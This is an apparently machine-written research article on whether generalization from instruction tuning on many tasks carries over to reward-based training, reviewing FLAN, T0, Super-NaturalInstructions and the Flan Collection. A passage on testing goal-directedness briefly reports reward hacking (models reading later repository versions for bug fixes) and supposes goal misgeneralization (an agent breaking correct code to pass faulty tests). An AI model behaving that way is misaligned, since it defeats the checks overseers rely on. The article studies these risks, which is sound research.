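# Does training on more tasks generalize the same way under reward as under supervision?

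## Two kinds of training and the argument that links them

Large language models are neural networks that generate text, and developers build them in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of existing writing and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Later stages, called post-training, turn this predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out work. They include instruction tuning, in which the model learns from correct answers supplied with each task, and outcome-based training, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces those that succeed. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers found that instruction tuning on more, and more varied, tasks made models better at tasks they had not been trained on. Developers now apply outcome-based training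 to growing collections of tasks, partly in the hope of the same effect.

### Learning from supplied answers

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the term instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They started with a 137-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 2.5 trillion tokens of web pages, code, dialogue and Wikipedia. Such a model continues text fluently but often handles a bare request badly. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten templates for each that put its task into words, and trained the model further on the mixture.

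One of those tasks is labelling the sentiment of a film review. The model receives the review and the question "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" The dataset includes the correct label, say "positive", and training makes the model more likely to give that answer to that input. After training, the researchers tested the model zero-shot, meaning with an instruction but no worked examples, on kinds of task that the training mixture had left out.

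### Learning from scored attempts

Outcome-based training needs a way to score answers, but it doesn't need example answers to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way. For a programming task, the model writes 16 answers to the same question, and the scorer runs each program against test cases that the designers fixed beforehand. Apart from a reward for using the required format, the score depends only on the final result, so the model can reason in any way.

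The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 programs pass and score 1, while the rest score 0, each passing program gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training makes the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less probable. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from that question. During this training, accuracy on the 2024 problems of an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

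When a program computes the score, as here, the reward is called verifiable. The model works in an environment, which consists of a generator of problems or situations, the actions available to the model, and the scorer. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a software repository with a failing test suite. The model can read and edit files and run commands, and the scorer checks whether the tests now pass.

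### The two objectives

Write x for the input, y for an answer and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives y in reply to x. Instruction tuning adjusts the model to maximize

log π(y*|x), averaged over the training examples,

where y* is the supplied answer. In words: make the supplied answer as probable as possible. Outcome-based training maximizes

E[R(y)], with y drawn from π(·|x),

where R(y) is the score of an answer and E is the average over answers that the model samples itself. In words: make the model's own answers score as well as possible on average. (In practice algorithms often add terms, such as DeepSeek's penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.)

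*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the supervised update as a reward-driven one. The reward is 1 if the model's answer y exactly matches the reference answer y* and 0 otherwise, and each update is multiplied by 1/π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x. The model produces y* with probability π(y*|x), so on average the multiplier cancels that probability and leaves exactly the supervised update. With this reward, the difference between the two kinds of training is the multiplier. If the model gives the right answer one time in a thousand, supervised training still applies the full update towards that answer on every example, while training on the reward alone reinforces it in only about one attempt in a thousand.

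Outcome-based training therefore depends heavily on what the model can already do some of the time. People Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. This is one reason to suspect that much of this training is elicitation, meaning that it brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Guo and colleagues themselves say the pretrained model has substantial potential for complex reasoning, which the reward unlocks.

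The other difference appears when many answers are acceptable. A review has one correct label, so both objectives are highest when the model gives that label with certainty. A programming task has countless passing programs, and all of them earn the full reward, including one that passes by a trick. Which of them the model comes to favour therefore depends on what it happened to try.

### The argument by analogy

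The case for expecting the same generalization under reward can be set out as follows.

1. Instruction tuning on more, and more varied, tasks raises a model's success on tasks absent from training.
2. The variety causes the rise. A model can get through a few tasks with rules peculiar to each, but as tasks multiply, methods that many of them share pay off better.
3. Outcome-based training also adjusts a pretrained model on a set of tasks, and developers can enlarge that set.
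4. Replacing supplied answers with scored attempts does not stop variety from having this effect.

If all four hold, success on unseen tasks will rise with the number of rewarded tasks. Call this the skill conclusion. A stronger one needs a further premise:

5. What rewarded tasks have in common is that reaching the specified outcome earns the score, so the shared method that pays best is to work out what outcome the task requires and find means to it.

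This would imply that a model rewarded on enough tasks acquires general steering, meaning that it adjusts its means to reach an outcome across unfamiliar situations, whatever mechanism produces this behaviour. We call this the steering conclusion.

The argument depends on premise 2 more than it may seem to. Wei and colleagues proposed that training on many tasks taught their model to follow instructions. If that is the shared method, an instruction-tuned model has already learned it before reward training begins, and more rewarded tasks would have to teach something else.

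Evidence that the training method matters also bears on premise 4. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) let robot-control models practise on varying numbers of tasks. One method trained the models to imitate their own successful attempts, which is a form of supervised training. Others trained a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, and used it to choose or improve actions. More varied training tasks helped on unseen tasks, but the methods with a critic generalized substantially better than imitation did. In this study, the effect of adding tasks depended on the learning method, so a result about one method cannot be assumed to hold for another.

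### Who draws the analogy

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) draw the analogy in a single sentence of *RLVE*. They found that models did better on unfamiliar puzzles when training covered more kinds of puzzle, and they liken this to supervised fine-tuning, citing Super-NaturalInstructions, a 2022 instruction-tuning study with more than 1,600 tasks. In both cases, they write, adding tasks matters more than adding data. The analogy is an afterthought, and their measured result doesn't depend on it.

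*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, June 2025) makes a bolder version of the argument. It claims that reinforcement learning is still where language modelling was before OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, when practitioners pretrained a model and then fine-tuned it for each task. Because GPT-3 was pretrained at a much larger scale, it could learn new tasks from a few examples. The essay predicts a similar jump in reinforcement learning once training covers thousands of diverse environments instead of a few.

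DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years working without a break at five minutes each. By the essay's estimate, using as much computation for reinforcement learning as leading developers then used for pretraining would require about 10,000 years' worth of tasks. To supply these tasks, the three propose "replication training", in which a model rebuilds existing software from a specification and the scorer checks that the copy behaves like the original.

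All three authors belong to Mechanize, which says it "builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI labs", so the company stands to gain if developers believe the essay. That does not make the argument wrong, but the essay reports no experiment that varies the number of environments. Its precedent is pretraining, where nobody counted tasks or held any out, so instruction tuning is the closer comparison. Models also learn from supplied text in pretraining, so the GPT-3 analogy, like one based on instruction tuning, has to assume that what holds for training on supplied answers also holds for training on scored attempts.

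Barnett and colleagues are also more cautious than their paper's title suggests. They concede that good tests are laborious to write and that copying software is an artificial exercise. They doubt that models trained this way would necessarily be competent at management or at planning outside narrow software domains. Their claim is a limited version of the skill conclusion, much weaker than a claim about general steering, for which theorists have offered separate arguments.

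### Why rising skill does not establish steering

A model rewarded for repairing software in hundreds of repositories might learn to run the tests, read the error message, go to the line given there, and apply one of a few dozen standard repairs. This routine would also work in repositories that were not in training. It would work more often if training covered more repositories, because the model would learn more repairs. Success on unseen tasks would then rise, as the skill conclusion predicts.

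The model might then get a program that fails because a database it relies on has stopped. The error message still points to a line, and the model rewrites that line. An agent trying to get the program working would have looked for other causes and restarted the database. The model's routine is a task-specific heuristic, a rule that works in the training tasks because of a feature that other tasks lack. Here, the feature is that the fault is on the line the error message points to.

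Real training gives similar grounds for caution. The model of Wei and colleagues improved on unseen kinds of task after learning only to give supplied replies to supplied inputs, with no reward for any outcome. Zeng and colleagues do reward results in their puzzles, but they bar the model from running code. They point out that anyone who merely wanted a sorted list would run a sorting program. They make the model sort by hand so that it practises reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking its work and backtracking. Those habits can carry over to new puzzles even if the model gains no tendency to look for another route to a result when the usual one is closed.

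### What a good test needs

A test of the skill conclusion has to vary the number of tasks while holding computation fixed, because more tasks usually bring more data and longer training, either of which could raise scores on its own. *Forge* (2026) comes close by keeping total data about the same, using 3.3 times less data per task for ten rewarded tasks than for three. The model scored 53.6 on outside benchmarks after training on ten tasks and 53.0 after training on three. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small enough that repeated runs would be needed to trust it.

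Puzzle generators make the control easier because even one can produce unlimited problems. Zeng and colleagues compared collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds of puzzle, each containing the smaller ones, under identical training settings. The amount of computation can still differ, because their algorithm discards any problem on which all attempts score the same and samples another. A collection full of problems that are too easy or too hard therefore takes more computation per update.

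The test tasks must differ in kind from the training tasks. Wei and colleagues grouped their datasets into clusters and counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from its cluster. When they tested how well the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, they also removed the paraphrase datasets from training because they were too similar. It is harder to separate new tasks from familiar ones for agents that act over many steps. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes new tasks in a familiar environment from unfamiliar environments, where the background knowledge, observations and available actions may all change.

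In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between tasks and environments, which they define by their rules. A thousand errands on one shopping site are a thousand tasks under one set of rules, and in their view only new sets of rules prepare an agent for unfamiliar ones. By this definition, many of the 400 "environments" in RLVE are arguably tasks, since the model always reads a problem and writes an answer. Even if a task is held out of post-training, the model may have seen thousands of examples of it in pretraining.

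To test the steering conclusion, experimenters have to measure what the agent pursues as well as how often it succeeds. Success rates on ordinary tasks don't reveal what it pursues, because the heuristic, the intended goal and the score all favour the same actions there. Experimenters therefore have to build situations where these favour different actions. They can block the usual means and leave another open, as with the stopped database, or make a high score possible without the intended result. Interviewees told Barber and Denain about models that could find a bug's solution by looking at later versions of the same repository. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and an agent may be very resourceful in doing it.

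A third possibility is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. For example, an agent that learned to make tests pass might break correct code to satisfy a repository's faulty tests. Its pass rate would be perfect, so the experimenter also has to examine what the agent did to the program.

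## FLAN and T0: the first experiments on the number of tasks

In 2021 two groups independently tested whether training a language model on many tasks described in words makes it better at types of task it was never trained on. Wei and colleagues at Google named their model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0, the model from BigScience, an open research project with hundreds of participants. Later models have overtaken both, so the scores below are of historical interest. The design of the tests still matters, as do the results of the ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a method to see what it contributed.

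### Holding out whole types of task

FLAN groups its 62 datasets into twelve clusters, including summarization, with eleven datasets, and natural language inference, with seven. In natural language inference, the model judges whether one statement follows from another. For example, given that the Russian cosmonaut Valery Polyakov set the record for the longest stay in space, it judges whether Russians hold that record. Each dataset has ten templates. Most state the dataset's task directly, but up to three reverse it, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. When a question has a fixed set of answers, the prompt lists them.

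Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, explain that they held out whole clusters rather than single datasets because training on one question-answering dataset might help with another. They therefore had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested, so "FLAN" refers to a family of models trained the same way. Each model was trained for 30,000 updates on at most 30,000 examples per dataset, which took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own chips.

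Instruction tuning raised the model's zero-shot accuracy a lot on some datasets and less or not at all on others. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 77.4%. On the first round of ANLI, a natural language inference dataset written to be difficult for models, it rose from 39.6% to 47.7%, where guessing gives 33.3%. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, it fell from 81.0% to 80.2%. With the template that did best on development data, Wei and colleagues' tuned model beat the zero-shot scores of the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

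Sanh and colleagues also held out whole types of task, but held out four at once and tested a single model on all of them: natural language inference, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion, and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). They chose natural language inference partly because most people can do it without training.

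Wei and colleagues and Sanh and colleagues drew the boundaries between task types differently. Wei and colleagues dropped the paraphrase datasets from training for the inference test. Sanh and colleagues kept them, arguing that a paraphrase requires each sentence to follow from the other, while inference runs in one direction only. Sanh and colleagues held out sentence completion because it might be too close to inference, whereas Wei and colleagues included commonsense datasets of that kind in training for the inference test. Both papers concede that the sorting is partly a matter of judgement, so a score on "unseen" tasks depends on how the researchers grouped the tasks.

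The test tasks were also held out only from instruction tuning, not necessarily from pretraining. Sanh and colleagues point out that some web pages simply list trivia questions with their answers, so a model pretrained on them has already had something like supervised training in answering questions from memory. Both groups searched the pretraining data for text from their test sets. Wei and colleagues found considerable overlap, mostly in the background passages and seldom in the answers, but no sign that it had raised FLAN's scores overall.

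### Adding clusters one at a time

To measure the effect of the number of tasks, Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters: natural language inference, commonsense reasoning, and closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer from memory. They also excluded two clusters that were too similar to these. They added the remaining seven clusters to training one at a time, starting with the one with the most datasets.

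| Cluster added | Datasets in training | Average on the three held-out clusters (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 11 | 49.9 | |
| Translation | 20 | 55.0 | +5.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 26 | 59.3 | +4.3 |
| Sentiment | 30 | 59.2 | −0.1 |
| Data to text | 34 | 60.8 | +1.6 |
| Coreference | 37 | 61.9 | +1.1 |
| A last cluster of two datasets | 39 | 63.5 | +1.6 |

The average rises by 13.6 points from the first row to the last and is still rising at the end, so the team suggested that more clusters would help further. Longer training does not explain the rise, since the recipe fixes the number of updates. But the number of distinct examples also grows, because the cap on examples applies to each dataset separately.

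The order of the clusters makes the result harder to interpret. Because the largest came first, the number of clusters and the number of datasets rise together, and the early steps add far more data than the late ones. The gain per cluster seems to diminish, from 5.1 points for the second to 1.6 for the seventh, but the gain per dataset doesn't, since the second cluster added nine datasets and the seventh only two. Anyone planning a larger collection would need to know which description is right, and we can't tell from these seven results.

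These results also don't show how much any one cluster contributes. Sentiment analysis added nothing as the fourth cluster, but it might have helped if it had come first, since the three earlier clusters may already have taught the model the same things. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show which training cluster helps each test cluster most.

In a second experiment, reported in the appendix, Wei and colleagues kept all seven clusters but varied the number of datasets, training on either one from each cluster or up to four. The larger selection raised performance on the held-out clusters by almost 10% on average, so adding datasets helps even without adding new kinds of task. They did not run the converse experiment, which would isolate the effect of variety by spreading a fixed number of datasets over few clusters or many.

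In the same appendix they varied the number of templates per dataset between one, four and ten. They had written ten to keep the model from overfitting to one wording. The number made little difference with one dataset per cluster and none with four. They suggest that a model of this size doesn't easily overfit to a single task. If so, preventing such overfitting can't be why variety in training helps, at least at this scale.

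### Model size, instructions and familiar formats

In FLAN's most surprising ablation, Wei and colleagues repeated the training on models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, with the same three clusters held out. Instruction tuning substantially raised the average on 13 held-out tasks for the two largest models but lowered it for the three smallest. The team tentatively suggests that learning some 40 tasks uses up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has enough left over to learn to follow instructions as well. They did not test this explanation.

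Another ablation asked whether the instructions themselves contribute anything, or whether training on many tasks would be enough without them. In one version the model saw only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. In another, each input carried the name of its task and dataset in place of an instruction. Wei and colleagues then compared these models with FLAN on four held-out clusters:

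| Training prompt | Test prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | 55.2 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |
| Task and dataset name | Instruction | 46.6 |
| Nothing but the input | Instruction | 37.3 |

The untuned model averages about 38 on the same datasets with prompts designed for GPT-3. Training on bare inputs and outputs left the model roughly where it had started, even though it used the same dozens of tasks and correct answers as FLAN. Training with names recovered about half of FLAN's gain. A mismatch between training and test prompts can't explain the rest of the shortfall, because the model given names in both training and testing did hardly better than the one given names only in training. The result supports the idea that the habit of reading a description and following it is largely what carries over to new tasks. It also fits the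 view that instruction tuning mainly teaches a format, which later experiments with very few tasks took further.

If the benefit comes through instructions, it should shrink on tasks that hardly need them, and it did. In seven commonsense and coreference datasets, the model has to finish a sentence or paragraph, which it practised throughout pretraining. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of them, and on two of those by less than a point. On ReCoRD, where the model fills a gap in a news passage, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.8%. This is negative transfer, a loss on one task caused by training on others, and it is easy to miss in an average over many test sets.

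Giving FLAN worked examples at test time as well as an instruction improved its scores in every task cluster, most of all where the answer has a complicated form, possibly because the examples show that form. FLAN also did better than the untuned model under prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters alone and learns a short string of numbers to place before the input. With 32 training examples per task, Wei and colleagues obtained average scores over eight tasks of 78 starting from FLAN and 64 starting from the untuned model. With the full training sets, the averages were 87 and 79. A full training set also conveys what the task is, so it should have closed the gap if FLAN's only advantage were in identifying the task. Instruction tuning may have taught the model something more, or it may have made the model more responsive to prompts of any sort, including learned ones.

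### T0: many authors, many prompts

T0 has 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as FLAN, and a different architecture. FLAN and GPT-3 are decoder-only models, which process text from left to right and predict each next token. T0 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network processes the whole input and the other generates the answer. Its pretraining also differed, because it started from Google's T5, which was trained on a trillion tokens to fill in pieces removed from a text and then on another 100 billion tokens to predict the next token.

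Sanh and colleagues wanted the model to be robust to wording, so they collected prompts from the public. Thirty-six contributors in eight countries were asked to write varied, even creative, prompts that a native speaker new to the task would still understand. The main model was trained on 39 datasets with about eight prompts each.

For each of 11 held-out datasets, the T0 paper reports the median accuracy over all its test prompts and the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the scores. A narrow range means the wording of the prompt has little effect on accuracy. The untuned model performed close to chance on most datasets. T0 reached 81.2% on RTE, a natural language inference dataset where guessing gives 50%, and 94.7% on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story. On HellaSwag, another completion dataset, accuracy rose only from 27.7% to 33.7%.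 T0 beat every version of GPT-3 on 8 of the 11 datasets.

#### More prompts per dataset

The first ablation kept the 39 datasets and changed the number of prompts for each: none (the untuned model), one, an average of 5.7, and an average of 8.03. The 5.7 version seems to use only prompts for each dataset's original task. The median scores, averaged over the 11 held-out datasets, were 43, 57, 60 and 63. Most of the improvement came from the first prompt per dataset. Going from one prompt to 8.03 raised the median on all 11 datasets and narrowed the spread on seven, which Sanh and colleagues take as evidence that varied prompts produce better and more robust generalization.

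The gain from extra prompts is smaller than it looks. Nearly half of the average increase between one prompt and 8.03 comes from one dataset, CommitmentBank (CB), where the median rose from 50.9% to 78.6%. Without CB, the extra prompts add about three points on average. CB's validation set, on which both groups tested, has only 56 examples, so a single question changes the score by almost two points. Wei and colleagues had the same problem with CB. The model they trained on dataset names seemed to beat FLAN at natural language inference, largely because of its CB score.

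#### More datasets

The second ablation used all the prompts and raised the number of datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55. Sanh and colleagues called the resulting models T0+ and T0++. The first ten added datasets had been used to evaluate GPT-3. Nine are for question answering, and the tenth is HellaSwag. The next six come from SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, and include coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation. These additions put three of the four held-out task types into the training data, so only natural language inference, which has five test sets, remained unseen throughout.

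The text of the paper reports that the median rose on all five at both steps. The full results, printed in its appendix, do not bear this out for the first step:

| Median accuracy (%) | 39 datasets (T0) | 49 datasets (T0+) | 55 datasets (T0++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 44.7 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 44.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 42.4 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| CB | 78.6 | 71.4 | 83.9 |
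| RTE | 81.2 | 65.0 | 84.8 |
| Average of the five | 57.3 | 52.9 | 61.9 |

Between 39 and 49 datasets, three of the five medians fall, and RTE drops by 16 points before recovering. RTE's validation set has 277 questions, too many for sampling error to explain so large a drop. Either the ten added datasets or something about that particular training run caused it. The claim does hold between the two ends of the range, since every median is about four to five points higher with 55 datasets than with 39.

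The model did not reliably become less sensitive to prompt wording. The spread between prompts narrowed on only one of the five test sets at the first step and on two at the second. Sanh and colleagues note that a failure to narrow is sometimes an artefact, because if a few prompts always fail, the spread widens as the others improve. They still conclude that adding datasets doesn't consistently make the model more robust.

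The three models averaged 46.6, 49.7 and 49.3 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that many researchers had assembled to be difficult and novel. The average rose with the first ten extra datasets but not with the later ones. On a logical deduction task, the score fell from 55.4 to 44.2 with the first ten and stayed low.

### Where the two studies disagree

FLAN's training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on new tasks, whereas T0's training greatly improved a model of 11 billion. The difference between 8 and 11 billion is too small to explain this convincingly, and a smaller model can also benefit on some tasks. Sanh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of T0 that did much better than the untuned 11-billion-parameter model on about five of the 11 datasets, scoring 85.1% against 48.9% on StoryCloze, but stayed near chance on the rest.

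The groups also disagree on prompts. Extra ones did almost nothing for FLAN and helped T0 on every dataset.

Sanh and colleagues suggest three differences that might be responsible. The first is that their model is an encoder-decoder pretrained to fill in missing text, a method that earlier work had found far more effective than plain next-token prediction. Nothing in either study contradicts this explanation, but neither group trained both kinds of model on the same tasks.

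They also point to T0's prompts, which vary more in length and style than FLAN's. FLAN always introduced the possible answers with the same marker, while T0's contributors could present them however they liked. This might well explain the disagreement over the value of extra prompts, since ten similar templates add little beyond what one provides. Google Research's *The Flan Collection* (2023) later gave some support to the idea that the form of prompts matters. Training on a mixture of prompts with and without worked examples improved results for both kinds of prompt, on held-in and held-out tasks alike.

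Their last suggestion is that T0 held out several task types at once and FLAN only one. That is true of FLAN's main results, but it cannot explain the results for small models, because Wei and colleagues held out three clusters together in their experiment on model size.

The starting models also differed, which Sanh and colleagues do not list among their explanations. Their untuned model was close to chance on most test sets, so its scores had little room to fall. It was poor at continuing text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 6.2%, while a GPT-3 model of similar size scored 72.5% (partly because of the test's format and because GPT-3 had seen some of the passages). FLAN's starting model was good at continuing text, and its test sets included commonsense tasks where this skill helps. Tuning could therefore lower FLAN's scores on those tasks much more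 than it could lower T0's. Checking this directly would require the scores of FLAN's small models on each dataset before and after tuning.

### How much a few points can show

In T0, a model trained on 55 particular datasets did better at natural language inference than one trained on 39 of them. The paper's three collections cover too narrow a range to show the shape of the curve, because going from 39 datasets to 55 is about half a doubling, and over that distance a straight line, a logarithmic curve and a curve about to flatten look much alike. The three models' scores also followed different patterns on the two groups of tests. They dipped and then recovered on one group, but rose and then levelled off on BIG-bench, where the results alone would have suggested that 49 datasets were enough.

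The cause of the difference is uncertain as well. The 55 datasets include kinds of task that the 39 lack, and one of the last six is BoolQ, whose yes/no questions about a passage resemble natural language inference. The improvement might come from the number of datasets, the new kinds of task, or BoolQ alone. Separating these would have required training on several random collections of each size, which would also have shown how much the results vary between runs.

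FLAN's seven points are better evidence, because they rise at every step but one. They still cover less than two doublings, from 11 datasets to 39, and the datasets were added in only one order. Together, the two studies give fair support to the premise that supervised training on more tasks improves performance on unseen ones, at least for some models and some tests. They give much weaker support to variety as the cause, because adding new kinds of task always meant adding datasets too. The shape of the curve became clear only when Super-NaturalInstructions extended the count to hundreds of tasks and found roughly log-linear growth, with a similar gain for each doubling.

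## Super-NaturalInstructions and the Flan Collection: from dozens of tasks to more than a thousand

Wang, Mishra and colleagues found log-linear growth up to 757 training tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022). In 2023 Google Research reported the same pattern for the Flan Collection, which has more than 1,800 tasks. Other results from these and later studies show that the number of tasks predicts little unless you also know which tasks they are.

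### What the benchmark contains

Super-NaturalInstructions contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, contributed by 88 people, some of them students doing coursework. Many tasks come from existing datasets and others from the intermediate steps of crowdsourcing projects. Some are synthetic, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. One dataset can supply several tasks, so the number of tasks is not directly comparable with FLAN's 62 datasets. Each task has a written definition and a few worked examples of correct and incorrect answers. The definitions average 57 words, compared with 8 in FLAN.

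Wang and colleagues held out 12 task types for testing, with 119 English tasks and 35 in other languages. They removed every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English experiments. They tuned T5, the pretrained model family that T0 also started from, and called the result Tk-Instruct. Unless stated otherwise, prompts in both training and testing include the task definition and two correct examples, so the scores are not zero-shot.

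The tests include both one-word labels and free text, so the team scored all of them with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. Let L be the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision P is L divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall R is L divided by the number of words in the reference. The score is

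100 × 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "the meeting starts at noon" and the model writes "the meeting is at noon today". The shared series is "the meeting at noon", so L = 4, P = 4/6, R = 4/5 and the score is about 73. The wrong answer "the meeting starts at nine" would score 80. For a one-word label, the score is either 100 or 0. ROUGE-L is therefore a crude measure of a single sentence, but when several models were compared, their average scores tracked crowdworkers' judgements almost perfectly.

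| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a worked example | – | 28.5 |
| Untuned T5 | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained directly on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human feedback. T0 improved greatly on its own held-out tasks, but on Super-NaturalInstructions it did hardly better than an untuned model of the same size. Wang and colleagues suspect that their prompts looked too different from the ones T0 was trained on.

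### Growth by doublings

To measure the effect of the number of tasks, Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on random samples of the 757 tasks. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised its score on the unseen tasks by a similar amount. They also varied the number of examples per task, and the score stopped improving at 64. More examples of the same tasks only lengthened training and risked overfitting.

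Larger models also scored higher, and each doubling of the parameters again added a similar amount, between three and four points. After training on all 757 tasks, T5-large, with 770 million parameters, scored 48.0, the 3-billion model 54.3 and the 11-billion model 62.0. The 3-billion model scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks, so T5-large, with about six times as many tasks, nearly matched a model about four times its size.

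The curve also allows a rough estimate of how many tasks it would take to match direct training on the test tasks. Suppose that the score S after training on n tasks follows

S(n) = S(n₀) + b · log₂(n/n₀),

where n₀ is a number of tasks for which the score is known and b is the gain per doubling. For the 3-billion model, going from 128 tasks to 757 takes log₂(757/128) ≈ 2.56 doublings and adds 54.3 − 48.4 = 5.9 points. That gives b ≈ 2.3 points per doubling.

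The 11-billion-parameter model scores 62.0, which is 12.3 points below the 74.3 of direct training. At 2.3 points per doubling of the number of tasks, closing that gap would take about 5.3 doublings. That is about 40 times as many tasks, an increase from 757 to roughly 31,000.

This estimate assumes that the slope from the 3-billion-parameter model holds for a model almost four times larger, and that the score keeps rising by the same amount with each doubling of tasks for more than five doublings beyond the data. The curve might flatten well before 74.3. The estimate also treats the two scores used to calculate the slope as exact. If the true gain between 128 and 757 tasks were 4.9 or 6.9 points instead of 5.9, the estimate would be about 65,000 or 18,000 tasks, respectively.

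The most doubtful assumption is that contributors could find another 30,000 tasks as different from one another as the first 757. Even if they could, at 64 examples each the training set would hold about two million examples. Wang and colleagues reached 74.3 by training on 1,000 examples from each of the 119 test tasks, or 119,000 in all. Training directly on the target tasks takes far less data when they are known, so training on many other tasks makes sense mainly when nobody knows which tasks will come up.

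The estimate also comes from 2022 models. *SkillSmith* (2026) describes the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, such as simple sentiment classification, as arguably trivial for current pretrained models. A model that can already do the test tasks has less to gain from more training tasks, so the slope would probably be different today.

### Many tasks in a single format

Wang and colleagues also trained the 3-billion model with different parts of the instructions and tested each version on several kinds of prompt. The scores are again ROUGE-L on unseen tasks:

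| Training prompt | Tested with the definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

A model trained only on examples scored 22.4 when prompted with a definition, less than half the score of the model trained on definitions. When prompted with examples, the model trained on definitions scored 13 points below the one trained on examples, a smaller gap. A model trained on both kinds of prompt scored close to the specialized model on each.

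All three versions trained on the same hundreds of tasks, but each got better at new tasks presented in the way it had practised. If they had learned to work out what a task requires from any clear description, they should have coped with both kinds of prompt. T0's low score on this benchmark fits the same explanation. Training on many tasks did not make up for the lack of variety in how prompts presented them, and the same could happen in outcome-based training if the environments differ in content but share an interface.

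### The Flan Collection

Researchers at Google combined FLAN, Super-NaturalInstructions and an enlarged version of T0's training data with smaller sets for dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning. They trained five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the whole collection of more than 1,800. Every subset included the same eight question-answering and inference tasks, so the team could also measure how adding tasks affected performance on held-in tasks. The held-out test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including the sciences, humanities, business and health.

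On MMLU, performance rose log-linearly with the number of tasks and was highest with the full collection for every model except the smallest. The second smallest, T5-Base, has only about 250 million parameters. In FLAN, instruction tuning had made models of up to 8 billion parameters worse on unseen tasks. So that failure must have come from something about FLAN's models, training or tests, rather than a general inability of small models to benefit from instruction tuning.

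Performance on the eight held-in tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. One likely reason is that each added task takes training and capacity away from the eight. A developer who cares about a known set of tasks would then stop adding others much sooner than one preparing a model for unknown tasks.

The team warns that its curve treats all tasks as equal, and its own comparison of collections shows how misleading that can be. With the same 3-billion-parameter T5, the zero-shot MMLU score was 35.6 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, 41.4 after training on the 62 tasks of FLAN, and 50.3 after training on the whole Flan Collection. On BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks selected from BIG-bench for their difficulty, FLAN gave the highest zero-shot score despite being the smallest collection, with 28.1 compared with 26.2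 for the whole Flan Collection and 10.4 for Super-NaturalInstructions. The whole collection did much better once the prompts included worked examples.

Format explains some of this. MMLU is multiple choice, and FLAN's prompts also list the answer options, while Super-NaturalInstructions has a rigid layout of its own. The score of 35.6 therefore doesn't show that the 1,616 tasks teach less in general, but a prediction based only on the sizes of the two collections would have put them in the wrong order.

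In another comparison, Google Research left out one source at a time from a mixture that gave all sources equal weight:

| Source left out | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3 |
| Dialogue | 47.1 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 46.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 46.8 |
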